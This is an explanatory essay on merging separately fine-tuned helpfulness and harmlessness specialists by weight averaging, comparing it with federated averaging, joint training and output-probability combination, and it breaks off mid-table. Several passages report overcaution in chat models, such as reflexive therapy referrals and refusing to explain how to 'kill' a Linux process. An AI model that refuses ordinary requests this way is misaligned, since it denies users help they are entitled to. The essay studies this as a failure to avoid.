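# Whether averaging separately trained value specialists yields a coherent aligned model

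## What is averaged and what would count as a coherent result

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples or scores, so that it follows instructions, for example, or declines dangerous requests. Because fine-tuning starts from existing weights, a developer can fine-tune several copies of one model towards different goals. Copies that are each fine-tuned towards a single value, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, are value specialists. Merging combines them into one network, most simply by averaging each weight across the copies. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes one such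 scheme, in which a separate model is trained for each preference and the results are combined later.

Federated learning, which trains one shared model across many phones or other devices without collecting their data, has used the same averaging step since 2016, so its researchers have had years to work out when that step fails. How much of their work applies to value specialists depends on what is averaged in each case and what counts as a good result.

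### How a specialist learns a value

Helpfulness can't be checked against an answer key, so developers collect comparisons in which people see two replies to the same prompt and pick one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving every reply a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an early assistant at Anthropic in much this way. If their reward model gives replies A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that people prefer A is $1/(1+e^{r_B-r_A})$.

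A reward model only estimates what people like, and hard enough training will turn up replies that score well for bad reasons. RLHF therefore usually includes a KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the full objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \kappa \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) \big].$$

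Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a reply, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a reference model, often the instruction-tuned model that training started from. The KL term measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. In practice, it is calculated by comparing the log-probabilities that the two models assign to each token $\pi$ generates. The constant $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty for differing from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

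If all the specialists share a reference, the penalty keeps them near the same behaviour, which should help when they are averaged. But the penalty can be very weak. Bai and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.001 and suspected that they could have left the penalty out. They also found that, for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so a specialist's higher score comes with greater divergence from the common start.

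Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict on a single prompt. Bai and colleagues collected a separate dataset for each. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for assistance and chose the better reply; for harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. A reward model trained on only one dataset did much worse than chance on the other, so it tended to get people's preferences backwards. Training on a mixture largely fixed this, and worked best for large models. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter model. They tentatively suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

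Some of Bai and colleagues' earlier language models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed even slight displeasure. The team attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, since a flat refusal scores well on hostile prompts and is easy to learn. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes chat models from 2023 that refused to answer a question about how to "kill" a Linux process, although it warns against blaming the training method for that.

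### Task vectors and weighted averages

Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of the starting model and $\theta_i$ for those of specialist $i$. The task vector, as Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues defined it in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), is the difference $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$: a record of everything that fine-tuning changed. Add it back to the starting model in full and the specialist returns. Add half of it and the result lies halfway there. A merge adds several at once,

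$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i c_i \tau_i ,$$

with a separate coefficient $c_i$ for each vector, the general form that appears in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025). If the coefficients sum to one, $\theta_0$ cancels out and what remains is the ordinary weighted average $\sum_i c_i\theta_i$. If they sum to more than one, the merge overshoots the average.

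Ilharco and colleagues mostly used one coefficient for all the vectors and tuned it on held-out data. With image classifiers, adding two task vectors gave a single model with 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and adding all eight gave 91.2%. But the tasks included reading digits, recognising cars and sorting satellite pictures, which rarely require different outputs for the same input. A second experiment is closer to values. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and left its general language modelling almost intact. At least one kind of bad behaviour therefore corresponds to a direction in weight space, but this does not show that two conflicting values can be added with as little loss as the image tasks.

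### The federated averaging loop

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed federated averaging (FedAvg) for phones, whose owners' photos and messages are private and whose uploads are slow. The algorithm runs in rounds:

1. Broadcast: a server sends the current shared weights to a random selection of devices, the clients.
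2. Local steps: each client trains that model for a while on its own data.
3. Average: the clients send their new weights back, and the server averages them, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples.
4. Repeat: the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

Much depends on the length of the second stage. Suppose that every client $k$ takes exactly one gradient step of size $\eta$ on its own loss $F_k$, using all its data, and let $p_k$ be its share of the examples. The average is then

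$$\sum_k p_k\big(w - \eta\nabla F_k(w)\big) = w - \eta\,\nabla\Big(\sum_k p_k F_k\Big)(w),$$

which is one step of joint training. Averaging weights and averaging objectives come to the same thing. From the second local step onwards the clients compute their gradients at different points and the equality breaks down, because each local model has begun to move towards its own optimum (client drift, in the federated literature). At the far end of the scale the clients train to completion and the server averages once. McMahan and colleagues cite a discouraging result about that extreme: even for convex problems, and even when all clients draw their data from the same source, the average can in the worst case be no better than one client's model.

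Neural networks are not convex, and for them the starting point matters a great deal. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks, each network on its own 600 images. The average of a pair was bad when the two began from different random weights, but when they began from the same random weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full dataset than either parent. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary, so independent training runs put matching features in different places and averaging mixes unrelated features. A shared starting point keeps matching features in the same places, and value specialists have one by definition.

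Tao, Mason and colleagues (2024), in *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning*, made the link between the two literatures exact. Take $T$ tasks and a single round. Federated averaging gives

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{\beta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\theta_t - \theta_0),$$

where the outer step size $\beta$ says how far the server moves along the average update, and $\beta = 1$ means plain averaging. Each bracket is a task vector. Task arithmetic with a common scaling coefficient $\lambda$ gives

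$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_t .$$

The two formulas agree when $\beta = \lambda T$. Merging two specialists with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a plain average. Merging eight with $\lambda = 0.3$ is equivalent to using a federated server with $\beta = 2.4$, which goes well past the average.

This identity between update rules holds whatever the specialists were trained on. Theorems about federated averaging therefore apply to a single merge when their assumptions hold. Many of them assume convexity, which no language model satisfies, and all of them measure success by an average of the separate losses. Tao and colleagues' language experiments merged models for instruction following, mathematics and code, so they don't show what happens when merging models trained on values.

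### Where the comparison is loose

In the standard federated setting, every client minimises the same loss on different data. If one phone holds pictures of dogs and another holds pictures of cats, a large enough network can learn to label both correctly. Value specialists have different objectives, so one reward model may give a high score to a reply that another scores low for the same prompt. If the two models rank different replies first, no single reply can be top of both rankings, however large the network is.

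The distinction between value specialists and federated clients is not sharp. Bai and colleagues' two datasets also differed in their prompts, with ordinary requests in one and provocations in the other. Some of the conflict between their reward models therefore came from differences in inputs, as it can between federated clients, and mixing the data was enough to resolve that part. The remaining conflict is on borderline prompts, where both values apply. Federated clients can also conflict on the same input, since two people may finish the same half-written message differently. The algebra of averaging is the same in every case. It produces a compromise between several objectives, which may or may not make sense as a set of values.

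Federated averaging differs from averaging value specialists in two practical ways. First, federated averaging can weight its clients by number of examples, but value specialists have no such natural weighting, so somebody has to choose how much harmlessness should count. Second, federated learning averages models because the data cannot leave the phones, whereas a laboratory that owns both reward models can train one model on both. The laboratory's reasons for averaging are convenience and flexibility. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), for instance, averages specialists so that the trade-off can be chosen after training. Since joint training is also an option in alignment, a merged model has to be compared with a jointly trained one.

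### Three standards for a good merge

The most demanding standard is that the merged model optimises the joint objective with the intended weights. If $R_i$ is a model's average reward on value $i$ and $p_i$ is the importance that the developers gave that value in advance, the merged model should score as high on $\sum_i p_i R_i$ as any attainable model. Setting the merging coefficients $c_i$, which weight the specialists in the average, equal to $p_i$ does not guarantee that the merged model strikes the intended balance between values.

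A weighted sum may also be the wrong target. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training that OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reward for a reply is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each scored from 0 to 1. An equally weighted sum would give 0.5 to both a perfectly helpful but wholly unsafe reply and a perfectly safe but useless one, while the product gives both 0.

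Pareto optimality is a weaker requirement. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model does better on one value without doing worse on another. Rame and colleagues point out that this is only meaningful relative to a set of attainable models, because better data or a better algorithm could always improve both values, so they hold the training procedure fixed when they compare models. With positive weights, any model that is best on the joint objective is also Pareto-optimal. The converse is false, since a model that maximises harmlessness and ignores nearly everything else can be Pareto-optimal.

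Consistency concerns individual answers, while the other two criteria concern averages. A consistent model applies one policy across similar prompts, so rewording a question without changing its meaning does not change the kind of answer the model gives.

A real question shows how these can differ. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects 230 consumer questions about over-the-counter painkillers. In one, a person has taken 500 mg of paracetamol without enough relief and asks about taking another 500 mg. The annotators marked the question as ambiguous because the person doesn't say how long ago they took the first dose. A model might approve the dose, only refer the person to a doctor, or state the dosing limits and ask about the timing. Suppose these replies score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2, 1.0 and 0.9 for harmlessness. The numbers are invented,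 but the ordering is plausible. Four models then compare as follows.

| Behaviour across rewordings of the question | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equally weighted score | Pareto-optimal | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always approves | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | yes | yes |
| Always sends the person to a doctor | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | yes | yes |
| Approves half the wordings, sends the other half to a doctor | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | no | no |
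| Always states the limits and asks about the time | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | yes | yes |

The model that always sends people to a doctor is consistent and Pareto-optimal, but it falls far short on the joint objective. If harmlessness carries more than seven-eighths of the total weight, however, the same model is the best of the four. It is Pareto-optimal in both cases, so evaluating it also requires the intended weights.

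If no attainable model could give the answer in the last row, the model that flips between approval and deflection becomes Pareto-optimal and ties for first place on the joint objective. An average over prompts cannot penalise this inconsistency, even though two people with the same headache would get opposite advice.

Existing models already show these gaps. Kousar and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini answered similar shares of the questions correctly (53.0% and 54.3%), but Qwen2.5-14B approved 14.0% of the forbidden doses and GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2%. A model can also be consistent without being accurate. GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer in 93.6% of repeated runs but was right on 54.8% of the questions. The 93.6% measures consistency when the same question is repeated, which is an easier test than rewording it.

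*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) studied how rewording affects refusals, using about 10,700 harmless prompts that resemble risky ones. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share, 4.65% and 4.66%. But 41% of Mistral's refusals counted as severe contradictions of its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. This gap probably overstates Qwen's advantage, because the two models' average contradiction scores were much closer (0.737 and 0.670) and the cut-off for "severe" seems to fall between them.

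*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on five wordings of each of 115 ambiguous requests. On average, models gave only safe replies to 53% of the sets of wordings, only unsafe replies to 21%, and a mix to 25%. Inconsistency is therefore too common to count as a distinctive sign of merging. A fair test has to measure whether a merged model gives mixed replies to rewordings of a request more often than a jointly trained model with the same starting point.

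Under the scores above, the helpfulness specialist does best by approving the dose and the harmlessness specialist does best by deflecting, so neither is trained to prefer the reply that states the limits and asks about the time. Joint training rewards that reply directly. An average might still produce it, since the starting model may already be able to state the dosing rules and ask a question, but the specialists' training gives no reason to expect it. Bai and colleagues found a version of this problem in their own data. Crowdworkers on the harmlessness task always picked the worse reply, so the dataset taught models what to avoid but not what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request would look like.

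## A single average of specialists

A developer who has trained a helpfulness specialist and a harmlessness specialist can average the two once. Rame and colleagues proposed this single merge in *Rewarded soups* as a substitute for joint training that needs less compute, and later work on it mostly builds on that paper. The name plays on "model soups", which average models trained on the same objective with different settings, whereas a rewarded soup averages models trained on different rewards.

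### The recipe and its two hypotheses

The recipe starts from one model that can already follow instructions. The developer makes a copy for each reward and trains each copy by reinforcement learning on that reward alone. The next step is a search over nonnegative coefficients $c_i$ that sum to one. The developer computes the average $\sum_i c_i\theta_i$ for each setting, scores each average on held-out prompts, then keeps the one that best fits the trade-off users want. The search requires no further training, and the chosen average takes no more compute to run than a single specialist.

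Joint training requires a new run for every set of importance weights $p_i$. Averaging covers the whole range between two values with only two runs, provided that the models in between perform well. Rame and colleagues split this condition into two working hypotheses.

The weaker hypothesis is linear mode connectivity. Two networks have this property if performance does not collapse along the straight line between their weights. Independently trained networks usually lack it, and the loss rises steeply around the midpoint. As *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains, the property normally appears only when two models share the early part of their training, or when somebody has rearranged one network's units to match the other's. Value specialists share all of their pretraining, so there is reason to expect it of them. Rame and colleagues ask for a demanding version, in which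 every reward of the average is at least the average of the specialists' rewards:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i c_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i c_i\,R_k(\theta_i)\qquad\text{for every value } k.$$

If the two specialists score 0.9 and 0.1 for helpfulness, their equal average must score at least 0.5.

The inequality rules out a collapse, but an incoherent model can still satisfy it. The model that approved a second dose of paracetamol for half the wordings and deflected the other half satisfies it, because that model scores exactly halfway between the two pure behaviours on both values.

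The stronger hypothesis, Pareto optimality, is that for every Pareto-optimal trade-off an attainable model can reach, some average of the specialists reaches it too. If this holds, then for any importance weights some average maximises the joint objective, and joint training offers no advantage except possibly convenience. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that both hypotheses rest mainly on experiments, but they prove approximate versions for a simple kind of reward, and the proof also shows where averaging fails.

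### What quadratic rewards predict

Close to its peak, a smooth reward looks like an upside-down bowl, so a quadratic function approximates it well as long as the weights stay near the peak. Suppose that each bowl is equally steep in every direction, with curvature $h_i$, and that specialist $i$ has reached the top of its own:

$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}h_i\,\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2 .$$

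The joint objective $\sum_i p_i R_i$ peaks where its gradient is zero, which means $\sum_i p_i h_i(\theta-\theta_i)=0$. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta^\star=\frac{\sum_i p_i h_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i p_i h_i}.$$

So the best model is an average of the specialists, with coefficients proportional to $p_i h_i$ rather than $p_i$. If the developer gives two values equal importance, but helpfulness falls off four times as steeply as harmlessness, the right coefficients are 0.8 for the helpfulness specialist and 0.2 for the harmlessness specialist. A plain average would be right only if the developer gave harmlessness four-fifths of the total importance.

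How much this matters in practice depends on how different the curvatures are. In an experiment on image captions, Rame and colleagues set the coefficients equal to the importance weights and came close to the best available average. But both of their rewards measured word overlap with reference captions, so similar curvatures would not be surprising.

Real rewards are not equally steep in every direction. Changing one weight may ruin a model's helpfulness and leave its harmlessness alone, while another weight does the reverse. Let $h_{1j}$ and $h_{2j}$ be the curvatures of two rewards along weight $j$, and assume that the curvatures act on each weight separately. The joint objective then has a separate optimum for every weight. At weight $j$, the best coefficient for specialist 2 is

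$$c_j^\star=\frac{p_2h_{2j}}{p_1h_{1j}+p_2h_{2j}} .$$

An ordinary average has to use one coefficient $c$ for all the weights at once. Substituting it into the joint objective shows how far it falls short of the optimum:

$$\text{gap}=\sum_j w_j\,(c-c_j^\star)^2,\qquad w_j=\tfrac12\,(p_1h_{1j}+p_2h_{2j})(\theta_{1j}-\theta_{2j})^2 .$$

With the best choice of $c$, this is the weighted variance of the ideal coefficients, multiplied by the sum of the $w_j$. Averaging therefore causes a loss only when weights have different ideal coefficients. These differences matter most for weights where the specialists moved far apart and the rewards are steep.

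Rame and colleagues turn this into a bound by asking how widely the $c_j^\star$ can spread. Define $M$ as the largest ratio, over all weights, between the two rewards' curvatures, always dividing the larger by the smaller. Let $\Delta$ be the reward that each value loses when its own specialist gives way to the other one, and assume for simplicity that the loss is the same for both values. Then

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{p_1^2p_2^2\,(M-1)^2}{p_1p_2\,(M-1)^2+M}\;\Delta .$$

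For two equally important values, the fraction simplifies to $\tfrac14\big(\tfrac{M-1}{M+1}\big)^2$. When $M=1$, the two rewards have the same curvature along every weight and the gap is zero. When $M=2$, the gap is at most 2.8% of $\Delta$, and it does not exceed 25% for any $M$.

In a network with billions of weights, $M$ is probably enormous, because some weight will matter a lot for one value and hardly at all for the other. The bound would then be close to its maximum. The true gap could still be small, because it depends on the variance across all the weights, not on the most extreme one. The derivation also assumes that every specialist reaches the peak of its own reward. RLHF with a KL penalty stops short of that peak, so the formula applies to the penalized rewards the specialists were trained on.

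### A model with two weights

A network with only two weights, $x$ and $y$, is enough to show what the gap looks like. Let the losses (negative rewards, so lower is better) be

$$L_{\text{help}}=\tfrac12\big[9(x-1)^2+(y-1)^2\big],\qquad L_{\text{harm}}=\tfrac12\big[(x+1)^2+9(y+1)^2\big].$$

The helpfulness specialist converges to $(1,1)$ and the harmlessness specialist to $(-1,-1)$, where each has zero loss. The helpfulness loss is nine times as sensitive to $x$ as the harmlessness loss, and the reverse holds for $y$, so $M=9$.

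When the two losses are weighted equally, joint training minimises their sum. Setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives $9(x-1)+(x+1)=0$, so $x=0.8$, and the same calculation for $y$ gives $-0.8$. Averaging the specialists equally gives $(0,0)$ instead.

| Model | Weights | Helpfulness loss | Harmlessness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | (1, 1) | 0 | 20 |
| Harmlessness specialist | (−1, −1) | 20 | 0 |
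| Equal average | (0, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Average with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3 | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| Joint training | (0.8, −0.8) | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The equal average is worse than the jointly trained model on both values. Here $\Delta=20$, and the bound for $M=9$ is $\tfrac14\times0.8^2\times20=3.2$, which equals the difference between 5 and 1.8. The example reaches the bound because its two ideal coefficients, 0.1 and 0.9, are at the ends of the range that $M=9$ allows.

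Changing the coefficients doesn't help, because every average lies on the line $x=y$ and the jointly trained model lies well off it. An average weighted far enough towards the helpfulness specialist to match that model's helpfulness has a harmlessness loss of 9.8. No average strictly between the two specialists is Pareto-optimal. Yet linear mode connectivity holds all along the line. Halfway between the specialists, the merged model has a loss of 5 on each value, while the specialists' losses on that value average 10, so a developer who checked only for a barrier would conclude that the merge had gone well.

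The jointly trained model does well because it sets $x$ mostly to suit helpfulness and $y$ mostly to suit harmlessness. Averaging halves each specialist's progress on both weights, including progress that barely harmed the other value. Curvature-weighted merging is meant to recover this lost progress by giving each weight its own coefficient. Repeated merging with short stretches of training in between can also end up closer to $(0.8,-0.8)$.

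A third way to narrow the gap is to train each specialist partly on the other's value. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei et al., 2025) interpolates between two models that generate traffic situations for testing self-driving cars. One is rewarded mainly for causing failures and the other mainly for realism, but each reward also gives some weight to the other objective. If the specialists in the table were trained this way, with 90% of the weight on their own value and 10% on the other, they would settle near $(0.98,0)$ and $(0,-0.98)$, and their equal average would have a loss of about 2.3 on each value instead of 5. *Bone Soups* (2025) applies a related idea to text generation.

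### Experiments on a language model

Rame and colleagues tested both hypotheses on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights that they had first tuned to follow instructions. They trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to a frozen network, which limited how the specialists could differ from each other. A KL penalty limited these differences further.

The main experiments concern one-sentence summaries. One reward model scored how complete a summary was, and another scored whether it was faithful to the source. The researchers trained a specialist on each reward, varied the coefficient from 0 to 1 and plotted the two scores. They plotted a second curve for comparison by running joint training several times with different importance weights. On both Reuters news and Reddit posts, the curve of averages lay above the straight line between the specialists, as linear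 mode connectivity requires, and had much the same shape as the joint-training curve.

The paper compares the curves by hypervolume, defined here as the area between a curve and an ideal point, so lower is better. Joint training scored about 8% better than averaging on the Reuters articles (0.340 against 0.367), while averaging scored under 1% better on the Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). This is a good result for averaging, which needs only two training runs.

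The summaries also stayed grammatical at every coefficient, and their perplexity, a measure of how predictable text is to another language model, changed smoothly from one specialist to the other. But averaging weights doesn't always produce a mix of what the two models would have written. The published examples all summarise one news story, about mobs in Malawi killing people suspected of being vampires. Neither specialist's summary mentions arrests, but the equal average produced a summary in which the mobs "arrested and killed" suspects. This happened even though faithfulness was one of the two rewards, but a single article can't show how common it is.

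In a further experiment, the researchers used the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts that Bai and colleagues had collected, trained four specialists on four reward models and averaged the specialists with equal coefficients. The average traded off all four scores successfully. The reward models differed in architecture and training procedure, but each judged whether a reply was an adequate answer, so they did not represent four different values. The experiment shows that averaging can reconcile four imperfect measurements of roughly the same thing, which is useful against errors in any one reward model. It provides little evidence about whether averaging can reconcile helpfulness with harmlessness.

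More recent evidence from programming supports the same conclusion. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares code-writing models trained with stricter or looser checks on their programs. Averages of two checkpoints recovered the trade-off that otherwise took a whole series of training runs. Across these averages, failures from exceeding time or memory limits gradually gave way to wrong answers. However, these rewards conflict much less than values can, because any program that passed the strict check also passed the loose one.

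### Rewards that conflict

Rame and colleagues observed that averaging did best relative to joint training when the rewards were similar. Averaging clearly beat joint training with BLEU4 and ROUGE, two caption scores that tended to improve together. Training on a third score, METEOR, made the other scores worse, and joint training beat averaging when METEOR was paired with BLEU1, a simpler version of BLEU4.

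Their image-generation experiments come closest to testing a conflict between quality and safety. Averaging beat joint training on two rewards that measured how attractive an image was. The researchers then added a third reward for images that a detector classified as safe for work. The detector flagged lower-quality images less often, so this reward conflicted with the others, and joint training scored higher than averaging.

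The paper concedes that averaging is likely to do worse when rewards are "fully antagonist", and gives two reasons. Specialists trained on opposed rewards will end up further apart, which may break linear mode connectivity. The curvatures of their rewards should also differ more, which raises $M$ and loosens the bound.

The curvature explanation attributes the failures of averaging to differences in curvature, which are distinct from conflict between values. Two values can have opposite optima and identical curvature, in which case $M=1$ and some average is exactly optimal, however severe the conflict. In the two-weight example, the conflict is fairly mild, since one model gets both losses down to 1.8 from a possible 20, but averaging the specialists does not produce that model. On the quadratic account, a single merge performs worst when a good compromise exists but lies off the line between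 the specialists. This is worrying for alignment, because the reply that states the dosing limits and asks about the timing may be such a compromise.

Joint training can improve on averaging specialists alone. In the captioning experiments, Rame and colleagues got better trade-offs when they added a jointly trained model to the specialists and interpolated through it. They acknowledge that this result counts against the strict Pareto optimality of averaging only the specialists. For conflicting rewards, they suggest first training one model on all the rewards and then specialising from there. This gives up some of the savings but would start every specialist from a reasonable compromise.

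### A shared start without pretraining

The quadratic analysis assumes that the specialists are close enough for the approximation to hold. A test in *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when they are not. The researchers trained two control policies for a simulated running robot called MO-Cheetah, one from a simulated teacher who preferred speed and the other from a simulated teacher who preferred saving energy. The policies began from the same initial weights, but nothing in the description of the test suggests that those weights came from a trained policy. The researchers then averaged the two policies' weights with different coefficients and measured how much reward each teacher would have given.

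| Coefficient on the energy-saving policy | Return for the speed teacher | Return for the energy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

At the midpoint, both teachers get about a third of what they get from the averages nearer the ends, so neither gains from the other's loss. The table omits the unmixed policies, but the models at 0.2 and 0.8 lie on the same line. The model halfway between them is far worse than either, so linear mode connectivity clearly fails.

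A clash of values can't explain the failure either. The speed teacher put 60% of the weight on the first component of the reward and 40% on the second, and the energy teacher did the reverse, so they agreed about a lot. Policies that Adikari and colleagues trained on both teachers' preferences did much better. The best of them scored 4,886 on a welfare measure that counts the worse-off teacher double. The same formula gives roughly 1,840 for the best average in the table, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because they come from different evaluation procedures.

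Rame and colleagues had reported success on a similar task. They averaged a "risky" policy for a simulated humanoid, rewarded only for speed, with a "cautious" one that also lost reward for large movements. The averages scored above the straight line between the two specialists' results, and joint training was only slightly better. But both specialists started from one policy trained for 500 million steps on a standard running reward, and each then trained separately for only 100 million steps. Most of their running ability came from that shared policy. The two experiments also used different robots and learning algorithms, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference, but it is the most likely cause.

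A shared starting point is therefore not enough for averaging to work. McMahan and colleagues got good averages from two small networks that shared random initial weights, but those networks were learning to read the same ten digits. The robot policies learned everything after they separated. Value specialists are in a better position because they get their language ability from the common model, and fine-tuning adds comparatively little. The risk is that fine-tuning goes on too long or changes them too much.

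### How far specialists can move apart

Even when models start from pretrained weights, connectivity depends on the fine-tuning. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports a favourable case, comparing language models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained by evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. Performance changed smoothly along the line between the two kinds of model, and models in the middle often matched or beat those at either end.

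*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), on the other hand, found that only some pairs of models trained from one base by different methods were connected. The line from a model trained by a method called RIFT to one trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) showed a sharp barrier beyond the midpoint. This failure is relevant because developers often use DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, to teach values. The measurement tends to exaggerate the barrier because it penalises the DPO model for writing longer solutions, but the researchers concluded that interpolation destroyed the solution even allowing for length.

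The length of training also matters. Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024), in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on mathematics and another on code, and combined them at intervals for a task that needed both. Each specialist kept improving at its own subject, but the combination improved quickly at first and then slowly got worse. Over the same period, the two models' internal representations (the patterns of activity they produce for the same text) became less alike. The paper uses "compatible specialisation" for what the models had lost, which is the ability to build on each other's work as they specialise.

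Their experiment kept both models and mixed the outputs of matching layers, so it does not test weight averaging directly. It suggests that the problem is partly in the specialists themselves, not only in how they are merged. More flexible ways of combining the layers reduced the loss on the combined task, but the best still had a loss of 1.17, compared with 1.04 for fine-tuning the original model on that task. Mixing some of the original pretraining data into the specialists' training to keep them compatible did not help.

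When specialists' weights are averaged, the effect of long training depends on how the specialists learn. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) averaged eight image classifiers after different amounts of training. When training updated all the weights, the plain average was most accurate (65.9%) after the full 2,048 steps. With low-rank adapters, it peaked at 65.4% after only 128 steps and fell to 60.3% by step 2,048, even though the specialists themselves had improved slightly. The paper attributes the drop to late training, when the models were mostly memorising a small number of difficult examples. Memorising them requires changes that differ between specialists and interfere with one another, and the merged models disproportionately forgot these examples. For a value specialist, the difficult examples would presumably include borderline requests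 on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training for news summaries and captions, and their averages stayed good throughout. They concluded that a shared pretrained start was the only condition for connectivity. But they trained their language models using low-rank adapters, a KL penalty and a low learning rate, all of which would have made the specialists drift apart more slowly. Doubling the training may not have been enough to make the averages worse.

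In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained low-rank specialists from Qwen 3.5 models in mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. They saved each specialist at intervals up to five times its best stopping point and took a plain average of all five. The average model's accuracy on the four subjects other than safety was highest when the specialists were a quarter to three-quarters of the way to their best stopping points. By the end of training, its accuracy had fallen by 14 to 23 percentage points.

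The specialists remained connected in the usual sense. Kozodoi and colleagues measured the loss barrier between pairs of them, which is the highest loss on the line between two specialists minus the average loss at its two ends. The barrier rose steadily with training but stayed below 0.35, which they regard as moderate. As in the two-weight example, the models between the specialists were usable but performed well below what the specialists' own skills would suggest.

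Stopping the specialists' training early improved the plain average's accuracy. But in the two larger models, the average refused harmful requests most often when the specialists had trained all the way to their best stopping point, later than was ideal for the other skills. Even then, the largest model, with four billion weights, refused only 25.5% of them, and after five times as much training it refused 6%.

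## Averaging weights compared with combining output probabilities

A developer can run two specialists side by side and combine the probabilities they assign to each candidate for the next token, instead of merging their weights. If the specialists were trained with a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the best combination, and the developer can judge weight averaging by how close it comes to that result.

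### The exact compromise

Take a single prompt $x$, and let $J_i(\pi)$ be the RLHF objective for specialist $i$: its average reward minus $\kappa$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Now define a policy that multiplies the reference probability of each reply by the exponential of its reward,

$$\pi_i(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z_i(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r_i(x,y)/\kappa},$$

where $Z_i(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for $r_i$ and substituting it into the objective gives

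$$J_i(\pi)=\kappa\log Z_i(x)-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$ and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi_i$, so $\pi_i$ is the best possible specialist. The same argument applies to the weighted sum of rewards $\sum_i p_i r_i$. If the importance weights sum to one, the best policy is

$$\pi^\star(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\sum_i p_i r_i(x,y)/\kappa}\;\propto\;\prod_i \pi_i(y|x)^{p_i}.$$

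The joint optimum is therefore the normalised product of the specialists' probabilities, each raised to a power equal to the importance of that specialist's value. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this result in a method called multi-objective decoding, which needs neither the reward models nor further training.

The formula assumes every specialist has reached its own optimum and all of them share $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\kappa$. It also assumes the intended reward is a weighted sum, so it doesn't apply to OpenAI's reward, which multiplies helpfulness by safety.

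An example with three possible replies shows what the product does. The reference model gives each reply the same probability, and the two values are equally important.

| | Full answer | Careful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
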